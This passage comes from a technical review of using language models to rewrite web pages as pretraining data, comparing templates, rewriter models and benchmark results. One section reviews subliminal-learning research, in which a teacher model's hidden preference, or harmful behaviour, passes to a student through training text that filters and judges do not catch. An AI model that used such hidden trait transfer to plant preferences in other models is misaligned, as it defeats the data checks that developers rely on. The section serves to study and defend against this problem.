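| Distill | 20.28 | 39.65 | 10.94 | 16.38 | 7.53 |
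| Extract Knowledge | 17.52 | 34.45 | 10.49 | 14.50 | 6.97 |

As one would expect, word problems help most on GSM8K, and tables help most on questions about tables. Less obviously, the largest change is on SQuAD v2, where the Math template scores 53.81, compared with 42.56 for DCLM. Because the categories are weighted equally, SQuAD v2 accounts for 0.94 of the template's 1.54-point lead over DCLM, and ARC accounts for another 0.46.

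The SQuAD v2 gain depends on the rewriter model as well as the template, so it does not establish that word problems by themselves teach reading. With the same Math template and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the score was 42.08, slightly below DCLM. The Table template beat DCLM on this test by 18.72 points with SmolLM2, the rewriter model used for the released dataset, but by only 4.81 points with Gemma 3 1B.

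On HellaSwag, all four new formats score between 7.38 and 7.71, well below DCLM's 9.25. Most of this gap comes from the choice of pages, because FineWeb-HQ scores only 7.51 without rewriting, and replacing half of it with rewritten text barely changed the score. The FineWeb pages with the lowest educational scores reach 8.95, which suggests that an educational filter removes many of the everyday descriptions that help on this test. Niklaus and colleagues instead present the low scores as a trade-off in which rewritten text improves factual knowledge and reading but weakens common sense, because it lacks the linguistic variety of ordinary web pages.

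Runs without any original text, where the four formats score between 6.05 and 6.99, give better evidence for the trade-off. Pieler, Bellagente and colleagues (2024) repeated the WRAP experiments at Stability AI and found the same pattern, reported in *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels*. Their student model scored 58.7 on HellaSwag after training on C4, 54.7 after training only on question-and-answer rewrites of C4, and 51.7 after training only on Wikipedia-style rewrites. The question-and-answer rewrites lowered its score on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, from 48.2 to 37.3, but raised its score on the harder set of ARC questions from 28.0 to 31.7. With equal parts of C4 and question-and-answer text, the HellaSwag score recovered to 60.1.

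### Whether the gain comes from resembling the tests

The four highest-scoring templates in the FinePhrase study all require a question and an answer. The benchmarks use the same format, and each test prompt begins with three solved examples. A student model trained on billions of tokens in this format may score higher just from familiarity with it, without any gain in knowledge or reasoning.

In the WRAP abstract, Maini and colleagues attribute part of the method's benefit to styles that closely reflect "downstream evaluation style". This isn't necessarily a flaw, since people also ask language models questions, but a higher benchmark score may overstate how much the model has improved at other tasks.

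Niklaus and colleagues distinguish better data in general from closer alignment with benchmark formats. They argue that structured text makes explicit the reasoning steps and relations that are hidden or noisy on the original page, so the student model learns more from each token. This is plausible, but they report no experiment that separates this effect from familiarity with the format. They also searched the training text for runs of ten tokens that match a benchmark item. The four new formats contained 735 matching documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 in the source pages. This rules out large-scale copying of test questions, but the search would not detect new questions written in the same form as the test, so the concern about alignment with benchmark formats remains.

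Other results in the study suggest that putting a page into a clear order helps by itself, and that questions may add to the gain. The Wikipedia-style template contains no questions, yet it scores 1.32 points above the source pages. The Tutorial template also has no questions and gains 2.48 points, about as much as the FAQ template. The question-and-answer templates score between 2.63 and 3.49 points above the source pages.

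Pieler and colleagues tested more directly whether pretraining on questions and answers only gives a student model a head start with the format. If so, later training on conversations should let models pretrained without them catch up. For each of three web corpora, they compared models pretrained with and without question-and-answer rewrites, after fine-tuning all of them on UltraChat, a set of dialogues. On one benchmark suite, the models with rewrites still led by 0.5 to 0.8 points. On another, they were level for one corpus and behind by 0.1 and 1.7 points for the other two.

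Pieler and colleagues interpret the remaining gaps as a sign that their data does more than train models for the tests. The gaps are weaker evidence than that, because their direction depends on the benchmark suite and dialogues are not the same as exam questions. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the models trained with rewrites scored 2.7 to 5.2 points lower in all three pairs, so training on questions and answers does not necessarily make a model better at doing what a user asks.

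The effect of training on a question also depends on the text that comes before it. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on questions about pairs of Wikipedia articles and measured the share of SimpleQA questions for which at least one of 128 sampled answers contained the right fact. The share was 34.76 percent for the starting model. It rose to 45.11 percent after about 8 billion tokens of questions and answers, but only to 38.93 percent when the source articles came before the questions in the training text. They suspect that when the articles were included, the model learned to copy the answers from them and didn't need to memorise them.

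Nemotron-CC's post-processing appends the question-and-answer pairs to their source segment. This probably teaches a model to find answers in a text more than to recall facts. The arrangement could be changed without changing the template.

### WRAP's comparison of styles

WRAP offers a cleaner comparison between prose and questions, because Maini and colleagues had the same model rewrite the same pages in both styles. They used 35 billion tokens of C4 and trained each 1.3-billion-parameter student model for 150 billion tokens.

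| Training text | Eight general tests | Five specialised tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-style only | 45.8 | 42.7 | 36.3 |
| Questions and answers only | 48.2 | 43.8 | 43.0 |
| Wikipedia-style and C4 | 46.7 | 40.8 | 36.5 |
| Questions and answers and C4 | 48.4 | 45.0 | 41.4 |
| Both styles and two copies of C4 | 47.5 | 44.5 | 40.2 |

The question-and-answer format scores highest on both sets of tests. Its 4.2-point lead on the specialised tests with C4 in the mix is somewhat suspect, though, because most of it comes from PubMedQA, a test on biomedical research. The Wikipedia-style student model scored 59.4 on PubMedQA without C4 and 46.2 with it. A 13-point drop from adding ordinary web text suggests that this test is unstable for models of this size.

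In WRAP's main experiment, a student model trained on C4 alone scored 33.5 on TruthfulQA, one trained on question-and-answer rewrites alone scored 44.0, and one trained on both scored 40.6. A student model trained on Wikipedia-style text from the same rewriter model scored only 36.3. If most of the gain came from the rewriter model correcting misconceptions, as Maini and colleagues suspect, both styles should have produced similar gains.

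The question-and-answer style therefore contributes most of the difference. The student model may benefit simply because TruthfulQA also consists of questions. Alternatively, asking for answers may lead the rewriter model to draw on its own knowledge more than asking for a paraphrase does, in which case the template changes what the student model learns about the world as well as how it writes. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the answers with the source pages, because the scores alone are not enough.

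Maini and colleagues also tested all four WRAP styles on 21 kinds of text from the Pile, using very small student models and a different rewriter. A student model predicted a kind of text better when the rewriting style resembled it. No style was best for every kind of text, and the four styles had similar average results. Choosing the best style for each kind of text would have improved perplexity by 16 percent, but a developer cannot know the best style in advance.

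They also checked whether any change to the wording would be enough. Replacing words with synonyms or deleting words at random takes little compute, but it worked much worse than rewriting with a language model.

### Using several templates together

The small experiments give little support for the idea that a mixture of formats combines the benefits of each. In WRAP, adding Wikipedia-style text to the question-and-answer text slightly lowered the test scores, though it slightly improved predictions on the Pile. Pieler and colleagues gained 1.7 points over C4 whether they added only question-and-answer rewrites or all four WRAP styles.

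In *BeyondWeb*, DatologyAI argues that varied rewriting helps mainly in long training runs. It also found that a conversational style helps only up to a point. Using several rewriting strategies kept helping as training went on, while the benefit of simpler recipes levelled off. DatologyAI reports that its mixture beat NVIDIA's rephrased high-quality data by up to 2.6 points on average over 14 benchmarks.

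Outsiders cannot check this claim directly, because DatologyAI did not release the data. Niklaus and colleagues could test only two templates associated with it, Continue and Summarize, and neither beat DCLM. That result does not refute a claim about mixtures. They also found that the benefit of varied templates levels off at about 20 billion tokens, but their runs were only about that long. NVIDIA trains on the output of several templates in runs about a thousand times longer, and none of these small experiments shows whether a single template would do as well at that length.

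### How the released dataset handles unsuitable pages

For the released dataset, Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 1.7B to rewrite FineWeb pages with the Math, Table, FAQ and Tutorial templates. This took about 14,700 GPU hours, while REWIRE used about 352,000 to produce 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model. Student models trained on the Table portion scored highest, at 17.18, 3.41 points above DCLM. With Gemma 3 1B as the rewriter, Math scored highest, so the ranking of templates depends on the rewriter model.

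The team released the text, templates and code, and says it did not filter for or against any topic. It also did not match pages to templates, so any page can go through all four, even if it has no numbers for a word problem or no procedure for a tutorial.

In one of the paper's samples, the source page is about Paul Revere Williams, a Black architect in Los Angeles. The Math template calls for a problem "based on the numerical data or relationships in the text", but the output is a question about who Williams was and a "solution" that gives a short biography with no calculation. In a larger check, 23 percent of SmolLM2's outputs for this template contained no digits.

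The Tutorial output for the same page starts with an introduction to a step-by-step tutorial on the architect's contributions, then summarises his career. The Table output lists his clients and adds a question about them. The template requires an answer based on the table, but the answer includes Danny Thomas, who is missing from it.

The FAQ template's instruction to "extract or infer the key questions a reader would have" gives the rewriter model more freedom than an instruction to restate. For a page about heart monitors, the output includes a question about insurance cover and the answer "Some insurance plans cover these devices." The template permits this question whether or not the page mentioned insurance, and the sample alone doesn't show whether it did, because the paper gives the page's location in Common Crawl but not its text.

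Benchmark scores were high despite these flaws, but the flaws make a template's name a poor description of the text it produces.

### Reading two templates line by line

The writer of a prompt template decides in advance, for every page, what matters, what tone to use and whose words to keep. Extract Knowledge and Distill are both short lists of instructions for producing informative prose, but they reflect different choices.

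| Decision | Extract Knowledge | Distill |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Easy, high-quality English, as in textbooks and Wikipedia | High-quality, clear English that is more readable |
| Length | No instruction | "Condensed", but more than a simple summary |
| Subjects | Focus on a list of disciplines | No restriction |
| What to leave out | Content without "useful facts or knowledge" | Whatever is not crucial, key or important |
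| Technical terms | No instruction | Keep them |
| Examples, reasoning and evidence | Keep them | Keep them |
| Additions | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Changes to details | Forbidden | Must remain accurate |

The Extract Knowledge prompt introduces its list of disciplines with "such as", so whether an unlisted subject qualifies is left to the rewriter model. The next instruction, to "disregard content that does not contain useful facts or knowledge", doesn't specify who the facts should be useful to or for what purpose. It may lead the model to drop a joke, a complaint, a prayer or an account of someone's illness.

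The ban on additions and alterations does not prevent this. It protects the details that the rewriter model keeps, but leaving out a sentence adds nothing and changes no detail. Consider an invented letter to a local newspaper:

> The new flood wall cost £4 million, and I think it was a waste. The engineers say it will hold for fifty years. My street flooded last winter anyway.

Under Extract Knowledge, the rewriter model might write that the wall cost £4 million and that engineers expect it to last fifty years. Both facts are about engineering and match the letter. The model could drop the opinion because it is not a fact, and the flooded street because it is a private anecdote. The complaint about the wall would then read like an announcement of it. But the template also tells the model to retain supporting evidence, so it could keep the flooded street.

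Distill does not exclude material by subject, so the complaint is more likely to stay in the rewrite. But the rewriter model still has to condense the letter and select what is "crucial". Distill's two goals can also conflict, since a text full of technical terms is not always more readable.

Neither template has an instruction to record who said something or to keep expressions of doubt such as "I think". Both prohibit additions, so a rewriter model that follows them will repeat any factual errors on the page. This suits a developer who wants the student model to learn what people have written, but it is a drawback for one who wants the model to learn what is true.

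The template that Zhou and colleagues wrote for pairs of articles prohibits attributions such as "According to Passage A" and includes the instruction "State the facts directly and confidently." The student model sees the questions without the articles, so a reference to "Passage A" would make no sense. Wikipedia articles are also fairly reliable, but the same instruction applied to a forum or a campaign site would produce text that presents claims as facts.

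### Which lines anyone has tested separately

Distill scores 1.36 points above Extract Knowledge in the FinePhrase study, three times the threshold for chance. The difference could come from the discipline list, the instruction to disregard content, the textbook tone or the instruction to keep technical terms. It could also come from repetition, if the two templates produced different amounts of text. Niklaus and colleagues changed whole templates, so their results don't show whether any one line caused the difference.

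The ranking of the two templates is not stable either. Zhou and colleagues applied three Nemotron-CC templates to Wikipedia and measured factual recall on SimpleQA. Extract Knowledge reached 38.69 percent, Knowledge List 38.60 and Distill 38.12, while the unchanged articles reached 39.23. The gaps are small and may be due to chance, but Extract Knowledge does not have the large deficit it had on web pages, possibly because nearly everything in an encyclopedia counts as useful knowledge, so the instruction to disregard content removes little.

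The WRAP styles provide the closest thing to a test of a single instruction. In the versions that Pieler and colleagues printed, the templates for the easy and hard styles are identical except for the words that describe the style. Student models trained only on the easy text scored 1.8 points below models trained on C4, and those trained only on the hard text scored 5.5 points below. Changing the description therefore moved the average by 3.7 points, although the easy text also contained only half as many tokens.

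The effect of requiring a question is harder to isolate. Knowledge List and Table both reduce a page to its main facts, and Table, which also requires a question, scores 1.72 points higher. But the two also differ in layout and other wording, so the question may not be the cause.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the discipline list, the instruction to disregard content, the ban on additions, the instruction to keep examples and evidence, or Zhou and colleagues' instruction to state facts confidently. A developer could test any of these by deleting one line, rewriting the same pages and training new student models. Generating the text can take as little as 8 GPU-days, the lowest figure in the FinePhrase study. Detecting small effects would take repeated training runs, however. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.2 points, detecting a difference of 0.3 points takes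 about four runs with the line and four without it.

Even then, the 12 benchmarks would measure only part of what the line does. They include questions about science, passages, tables and arithmetic, but don't test whether the student model has learned to attribute opinions to the people who hold them. For example, all 12 scores could stay the same even if a line removed every dissenting letter about a flood wall.

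## Choosing the rewriter model

The choice of rewriter model affects the text a given template produces and largely determines how much compute the rewriting takes. Developers' choices range from 1.7 billion parameters for FinePhrase to 70 billion for REWIRE, and NVIDIA moved from 12 billion to 30 billion for Nemotron-CC. In the FinePhrase study, Niklaus and colleagues found that moving up to a rewriter with 12 or 27 billion parameters multiplied GPU time by 5 to 10.

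### Results by size

To see how much the extra GPU time helps, the team used Gemma 3 models of five sizes to rewrite pages with the Math template. They trained student models of four sizes on each set of rewrites, using 21 billion tokens per run.

| Rewriter | 500M student | 1.2B student | 2.9B student | 6.2B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 10.96 | 13.80 | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1B | 12.14 | 15.31 | 15.97 | 16.85 |
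| 4B | 11.50 | 15.06 | 14.75 | 16.69 |
| 12B | 11.49 | 14.68 | 16.40 | 17.06 |
| 27B | 11.50 | 14.76 | 15.72 | 16.69 |

The smallest rewriter gave the lowest score for every student, and moving from 270 million to 1 billion parameters added 1.2 to 2.5 points. Above 1 billion, the scores leveled off. The 1B rewriter did best for the two smaller students and the 12B rewriter for the two larger ones, but the 12B rewriter's lead for the largest student was only 0.21 points, which could easily be chance.

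Scores still vary along the plateau, however. For the 2.9-billion-parameter student, the 4B and 12B rewriters differ by 1.65 points, several times the variation between random seeds at that size. That seed variation doesn't measure how much the score would change if the same rewriter produced a second set of texts.

The larger students also trained on very little text for their size. A model with 6.2 billion parameters that trains on 21 billion tokens gets fewer than four tokens per parameter, and production runs are hundreds of times longer. The table therefore gives little evidence about whether a better rewriter improves the student late in a long run.

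The flat average also hides two opposite trends. The next table shows the 1.2-billion-parameter student's results on SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) and GSM8K (school math problems). Its last column averages the five benchmark categories other than reading comprehension.

| Rewriter | SQuAD v2 | GSM8K | Average without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 44.42 | 10.60 | 10.26 |
| 1B | 53.81 | 12.36 | 11.39 |
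| 4B | 46.03 | 13.51 | 11.55 |
| 12B | 43.39 | 13.96 | 11.55 |
| 27B | 42.08 | 14.30 | 11.80 |

GSM8K scores rise with every step in rewriter size, while SQuAD v2 scores fall beyond 1B. With the reading tests excluded, the 27B rewriter scores 0.4 points higher than the 1B rewriter, and nearly all of that lead comes from GSM8K. A developer who wants word problems mainly to teach arithmetic may therefore have a reason to use a larger model, even though the overall score doesn't justify one.

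Niklaus and colleagues see the same saturation in SmolLM2, a family of small models from Hugging Face. With the Tutorial template, the models scored 12.69 (135 million parameters), 14.45 (360 million) and 15.88 (1.7 billion). These scores show that a rewriter can be too small. But they rise at every step and the family has no larger model, so they don't show at what size a larger rewriter stops helping.

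The team also compared Gemma 3 1B with Gemma 3 12B on four other templates, using both high-quality and low-quality pages. The larger model was clearly ahead in one of the eight comparisons (Continue on high-quality pages, by 1.06 points) and clearly behind in four. It did worst with Summarize on high-quality pages, where it trailed by 1.48 points. This is odd, since a larger model should write better summaries, but it may write shorter ones, which the team would have had to repeat more often during training.

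### Whether some rewriting needs a large model

According to Niklaus and colleagues, REWIRE reached the opposite conclusion, that rewriting low-quality pages requires the reasoning ability of a large model. Its template, which includes a written planning stage, also demands more of the model than most templates do.

Model size mattered somewhat with this Guided Rewrite template. Gemma 3 scored 13.29 at 270M, 13.73 at 1B, 14.58 at 4B, 14.33 at 12B and 14.24 at 27B. The 0.85-point gain from 1B to 4B is larger than chance would usually produce, and Niklaus and colleagues attribute it to the template's multi-step format. The size a developer needs therefore depends on the rewriting task, although even here scores did not improve beyond 4B.

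This does not quite refute REWIRE's claim, which concerns low-quality pages. The Guided Rewrite runs used high-quality pages, and no rewriter in the study had 70 billion parameters. The four of the eight comparisons that used low-quality pages are more relevant. In those, the 12B model led only with the Tutorial template, by 0.44 points, but these templates are simpler than REWIRE's.

An easier template can let a developer use a smaller model. Gemma 3 1B with the Math template scored 15.31, higher than Guided Rewrite scored at any model size. Generating the Guided Rewrite text with the 27B model took more than 15 GPU-months.

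Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, put the minimum useful size of the rewriter higher. They had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite Common Crawl pages, either as clear, encyclopedia-like prose or as questions and answers. They then trained about 200 student models with 1 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens each, with rewritten text making up 0.5 to 20 percent of the mix. They measured validation loss, the logarithm of perplexity.

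Text from the 8B rewriter was consistently more useful than text from the 3B one. The 70B rewriter's questions and answers were about as useful as the 8B model's, and its prose was consistently worse. Kang and colleagues suggest that how a model follows instructions, how varied its output is, or its stylistic quirks may matter more than its size, but the experiment does not separate these factors.

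DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* found only marginal gains from increasing the rewriter from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, which places it between the other two studies. Across the three, gains levelled off at about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The studies differ in model family, templates and measure, any of which could move the threshold. The pages may matter too. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered Common Crawl, and if messy pages are harder to rewrite, a 3B model would fall short there sooner than on FineWeb-HQ. That would be a weak version of REWIRE's claim. None of the three studies found that a rewriter with tens of billions of parameters improved the student's overall results.

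A small rewriter can be enough because the page supplies the facts, as Maini and colleagues argued for WRAP. DatologyAI tested a related idea by comparing web-page summaries, which an 8-billion-parameter model wrote from a one-line instruction, with Cosmopedia, which a much larger model wrote from topic prompts. Student models trained on the two datasets scored less than half a point apart, and both scored more than a point above a model trained only on web text.

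*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports a similar preliminary result. Models continued training on rephrasings of 1.3 million tokens, a tiny amount by pretraining standards, and then answered questions about the content. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters improved even when they trained on their own rephrasings, so a rewriter can help without being stronger than the student. Larger students gained more, and making the rewriter more capable eventually stopped helping.

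### Results by model family

Results differ more between model families than between model sizes. Niklaus and colleagues compared six rewriters with roughly 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, averaging each one's results over the Math, Table, FAQ and Tutorial templates. SmolLM2 scored 16.55, Falcon 3 scored 15.54, and the other four scored between 14.49 and 14.87. All six beat DCLM, which scored 13.77.

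SmolLM2 came first on 11 of the 12 benchmarks, often by very little. About half of its lead over the average of the other five comes from SQuAD v2, where it scored 59.67 and no other family scored above 51.55. Falcon 3 and Qwen 3 were also 1.7-billion-parameter models, so size does not explain the lead. With the Tutorial template, even the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 did about as well as Gemma 3 12B (14.45 against 14.23).

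An earlier comparison by Pieler and colleagues suggested that a model's family matters more than its size. In 2024 they turned English web pages into questions and answers with Mistral 7B and three sizes of Qwen2, then mixed these with the original pages. The original pages alone gave an average of 56.4. Mistral raised it to 58.0, Qwen2 1.5B to 57.4, and Qwen2 7B to 57.0, the smallest gain of the four.

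The evidence for their conclusion that model families differ more than model sizes is weak. The 7B Mistral and Qwen2 models differ by 1.0 points, and the three Qwen2 sizes differ by at most 0.4. The Mistral rewrites used a version of the WRAP template, while the Qwen2 rewrites used a newer template with simpler post-processing. The change of template may therefore explain part of the gap between families.

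DatologyAI reports that most model families work about equally well as rewriters and that a model's general quality does not predict how useful its rewrites will be. This is broadly consistent with the FinePhrase results, in which four of the six families performed about equally well. Developers therefore can't rely on a leaderboard to choose a rewriter and have to generate a sample with each candidate and train a model on it.

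### Template collapse

Niklaus and colleagues attribute SmolLM2's lead over Qwen 3 to template collapse, meaning that Qwen 3's output is very uniform and gives the student model little new to learn. They compared 1,000 outputs from each model for the Math template. Every Qwen 3 output had a distinct problem and solution, while only 68 percent of SmolLM2's contained a complete solution. SmolLM2's outputs also varied more in length, from 4 to 4,000 tokens, compared with 100 to 2,600 for Qwen 3.

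They then audited 10,000 Math outputs from each of the six families, counting the different openings (the first ten characters), the outputs with no digits, and the correct equations. The scores in the table are averages over four templates, so they cover more than the audited text.

| Rewriter | Score | Distinct openings | Outputs with the commonest opening | Outputs without digits | Correct equations |
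|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 16.55 | 1,897 | 3,235 | 23.0% | 57.3% |
| Falcon 3 | 15.54 | 476 | 3,733 | 2.1% | 71.1% |
| Granite 3.1 | 14.87 | 1,627 | 1,152 | 1.9% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 14.79 | 1,041 | 2,481 | 0.7% | 71.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 14.72 | 1,857 | 3,559 | 7.7% | 68.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 14.49 | 40 | 7,619 | 0.1% | 78.9% |

SmolLM2 scores highest even though it often fails to write a math problem and gets more than 40% of its equations wrong, while Qwen 3 follows the instruction almost perfectly and scores lowest. Niklaus and colleagues conclude from this that variety in the training text matters more than strict adherence to the format.

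### Whether variety explains the ranking

The other four families do not support that conclusion. Gemma 3 has almost as many openings as SmolLM2 and scores 1.83 points lower. Falcon 3 has about a quarter as many as Gemma 3 and ranks second. Across all six families, the rank correlation between the number of openings and the score is about 0.5, which is weak evidence with so few cases. Without SmolLM2, the correlation drops to 0.1.

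With only six families, correlations can seem to support almost any explanation. For example, the rank correlation between correct equations and the score is about −0.7, stronger than the one for openings, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that incorrect equations help a student model.

Counting openings is also a crude measure of variety. The Qwen 3 sample printed in the paper starts with the bold heading "Problem:", and the heading and its formatting marks fill the first ten characters. A problem about a rotating disc and one about bread prices would therefore count as having the same opening. Deleting the heading from every text in post-processing would remove most of the measured collapse without changing how varied the problems are.

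Niklaus and colleagues also used the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different texts in a collection, here judged by meaning. They report a correlation of −0.29 between rigid formatting and the student's performance. This is statistically significant but accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation. Reaching that level of significance would take nearly 80 data points, so the figure presumably pools runs that differ in template or other settings as well as in family. Any of these differences could affect both uniformity and scores.

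Variety may still help, but comparing model families can't isolate its effect because the families also differ in other ways. A better test would keep Qwen 3, vary only the uniformity of its output, for example by removing the headings or rotating through several wordings of the template, and then train new students. The result would matter to NVIDIA, which rephrases with Qwen3-30B-A3B. That model may behave differently from the smaller 1.7-billion-parameter version, the only Qwen 3 model in the audit.

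The errors matter whatever the explanation. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 for the released FinePhrase dataset, so if the audited rates hold there, over 40 percent of the equations in its Math portion are wrong. Their benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting the damage because students this small learn very little arithmetic from any of these texts. Averaged over the four templates, GSM8K scores lay between 11.20 and 11.71 for all six families, not far above the 10.85 for the original pages. A larger student might well learn the mistakes.

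### Whether practice in rewriting explains it

Niklaus and colleagues also propose a different explanation, that SmolLM2 had already been trained to rewrite text before it was used with FinePhrase templates. Its instruction-tuning data includes a set of rewriting tasks called Smol-Rewrite. This would explain why a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 can perform about as well as a much larger Gemma.

The audit makes the simplest version of this harder to believe, because a model skilled at rewriting should not ignore the instruction so often. But practice in ordinary rewriting may teach a model to stay close to the source. When SmolLM2 was asked to turn a page about an architect's life into a word problem, it wrote a short biography, which is a reasonable rewrite of the page but a poor response to the Math template. Such prose keeps more of the page's facts than a calculation does, and it could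 help a student model answer questions about passages, where SmolLM2 has its largest lead.

If that is right, SmolLM2's high score comes partly from text that is not in the prompted format. A simple check would be to split the Math outputs into those with and without digits and train a student on each. To test the effect of practice at rewriting, a developer could instruction-tune another small model with and without Smol-Rewrite and compare the two as rewriters. Falcon 3's second place would still need a separate explanation.

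Practice explains the six scores slightly better than the other explanation does, because it does not predict that Gemma 3 would do well. But it is less tested, since it is based on one fact about one model family.

### Traits that pass from rewriter to student

A student model can pick up visible habits, such as a fixed heading, a wrong sum or a confident tone, from any rewriter's text. Kang and colleagues name inherited bias as another risk of this kind, but they did not audit for it, and the FinePhrase benchmarks don't measure opinions or preferences.

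In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training text in which a reader cannot find it. Cloud and colleagues first showed the effect in 2025. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), they gave a teacher model a trait such as a love of cats, often just by stating it in a system message. They then had the teacher respond to unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on the responses. When asked about animals, students often shared the teacher's preference, although the training data consisted only of numbers.

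The best evidence on rephrasing comes from *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), which replaced the numbers with paraphrases. Teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The researchers used a system message to tell the teacher that it loved a certain animal, thought about it all the time and should imbue its answers with that love. In the request itself, they told it to paraphrase faithfully and said its own views were irrelevant.

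The teacher paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, about 15 times each. Another model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the team discarded any that scored 0.95 or lower or contained words linked to the animal. They fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases for ten passes. They trained a control student on paraphrases that the same model wrote without the system message. Both students then answered each of 50 questions about their favourite animal 200 times.

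| Animal | Increase over the control (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (could be chance) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The team next gave the teacher sentences that insulted the animal, such as a claim that dolphins are bullies. The teacher paraphrased the insults faithfully, but the student's preference for the animal still rose, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Students trained on the control's paraphrases of the same insults showed no significant change, so training on text about dolphins does not by itself explain the effect.

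A second judge model rejected only about 1 to 2 percent of the accepted paraphrases. But Gisler and colleagues concede that both judges may have missed slight differences in meaning, and no people systematically checked the paraphrases for fidelity. Such differences are a real possibility because the system message explicitly asked the teacher to let its love show. The results also vary widely by animal, and the effects were large for only two of the five.

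### How far these results reach

The experiment resembles rephrasing in that one model restates given sentences and another trains on the result, but four of its conditions differ.

The most important condition for subliminal learning is a shared model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same one. A student in pretraining usually starts from random weights, and NVIDIA's Nemotron models do not descend from the Mistral and Qwen models that rewrote their training pages. Gisler and colleagues describe the evidence for transfer between different models as mixed. In 2025, Draganov and colleagues found some transfer between different models using ordinary prose, but the text still contained traces of the trait, so the students could have learned it from those traces.

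The student also saw the paraphrasing instruction and the original sentence before each paraphrase, as the teacher had. Schrodi and colleagues found in 2025 that transfer weakened when the student's prompt was worded differently from the teacher's. Rephrased training text normally omits the prompt template, so the student's context differs from the teacher's much more than in that test.

Training in these studies also differs from pretraining, because researchers fine-tune a finished model on a small dataset. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), for example, uses 10,000 samples and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, there is less reason to expect the effect in pretraining, which changes all the weights.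 OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the GPT-4.1 nano results depend on LoRA.

The only trait Gisler and colleagues tested was a liking for animals. Cloud and colleagues transmitted broadly harmful behaviour through number sequences, but it is an open question whether faithful paraphrases can transmit it too.

These experiments therefore give little reason to expect hidden transfer in ordinary pretraining on another developer's rewrites. Mid-training can come closer to the experiments' conditions. A developer might instruction-tune its own base model, use the result to rewrite web pages, and continue training the same base model on the rewrites. The rewriter and student would then derive from the same model, and a preference in the rewriter might reach the student even if every rewrite is faithful. The missing template and the mixed-in data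 could still weaken the effect, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

In such a case, reading the rewrites or filtering them for suspicious words would offer little protection, since the paraphrases in the experiment passed both checks. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the generating model for unwanted traits and tracking where training data came from. The test would have to include the system message as well as the model, because in their experiment the trait came entirely from a few sentences of instructions that appeared nowhere in the student's training data.

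## Choosing which pages to rewrite and how much original text to keep

A developer with a template and a rewriter model still has to choose which pages to rewrite. Good pages are scarce, and a student model can learn from them without any rewriting. Poor pages are plentiful but usually discarded, so rewriting would add the most training text if it made them usable. Published results seem to conflict on whether it does, and much of the conflict comes from differences in the original text that each team mixed with the rewrites.

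### How REWIRE reuses discarded pages

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, designed REWIRE for pages that quality filters throw away. They started from the pool that DCLM was filtered from, made up of Common Crawl pages that passed simple rules on repetition, length and web address. DCLM's developers scored these pages with fastText, a small, fast text classifier, and kept only the best tenth. REWIRE sends the whole pool to the rewriter model, including that tenth. The rules have already removed the worst pages, so most of the source data is mediocre.

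The prompt template presents each page as a draft by an AI assistant trying to solve a problem. The rewriter, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, must first work out what the draft was for, take the role of an expert and write a plan. It then writes an improved version with "more coherent and in-depth reasoning" and without noise or digressions. This version must be at least as long as the draft, and markers separate it from the planning so that a program can extract it.

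Finally, a second fastText classifier scores the rewrites, and the team keeps the top-scoring tenth. They trained this classifier to distinguish instruction data and popular explanatory posts from Reddit from randomly chosen rewrites. The team therefore discards nine tenths of the rewritten text, which wastes the GPU time used to generate it.

REWIRE goes further than most rephrasing because the rewriter model may fill gaps from its own knowledge. One source page in the paper is machine-generated spam that repeats the phrase "insert excel into onenote" among random words such as "sympetalous". Llama took only the topic from this page and wrote a tidy guide with three methods for putting a spreadsheet into OneNote. In another sample, a clumsily written page about surgery without blood transfusions becomes clear prose, but the rewrite adds a claim that was not in the original, that avoiding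 transfusions lowers the risk of complications.

### REWIRE's results

The team trained student models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The scores below are averages over 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is the score expected from guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Training text | 1B student | 3B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tenth of the original pages | 28.9 | 36.2 | 42.0 |
| Best tenth of the rewrites | 27.0 | 31.7 | – |
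| Both, in equal parts | 29.9 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Both, 60 percent original | – | 37.5 | – |
| Best tenth of a pool twice as large | 29.4 | 36.9 | 42.5 |

Nguyen and colleagues report that adding rewrites raised the average score by 1.0, 1.3 and 2.5 points at three model sizes. The 1.3-point gain depends on the 60:40 mix, since an equal mix raised the average by only 0.2 points at the same model size. On MMLU, which is not part of the average, the 7B student improved much more, from 32.6 to 44.7 percent.

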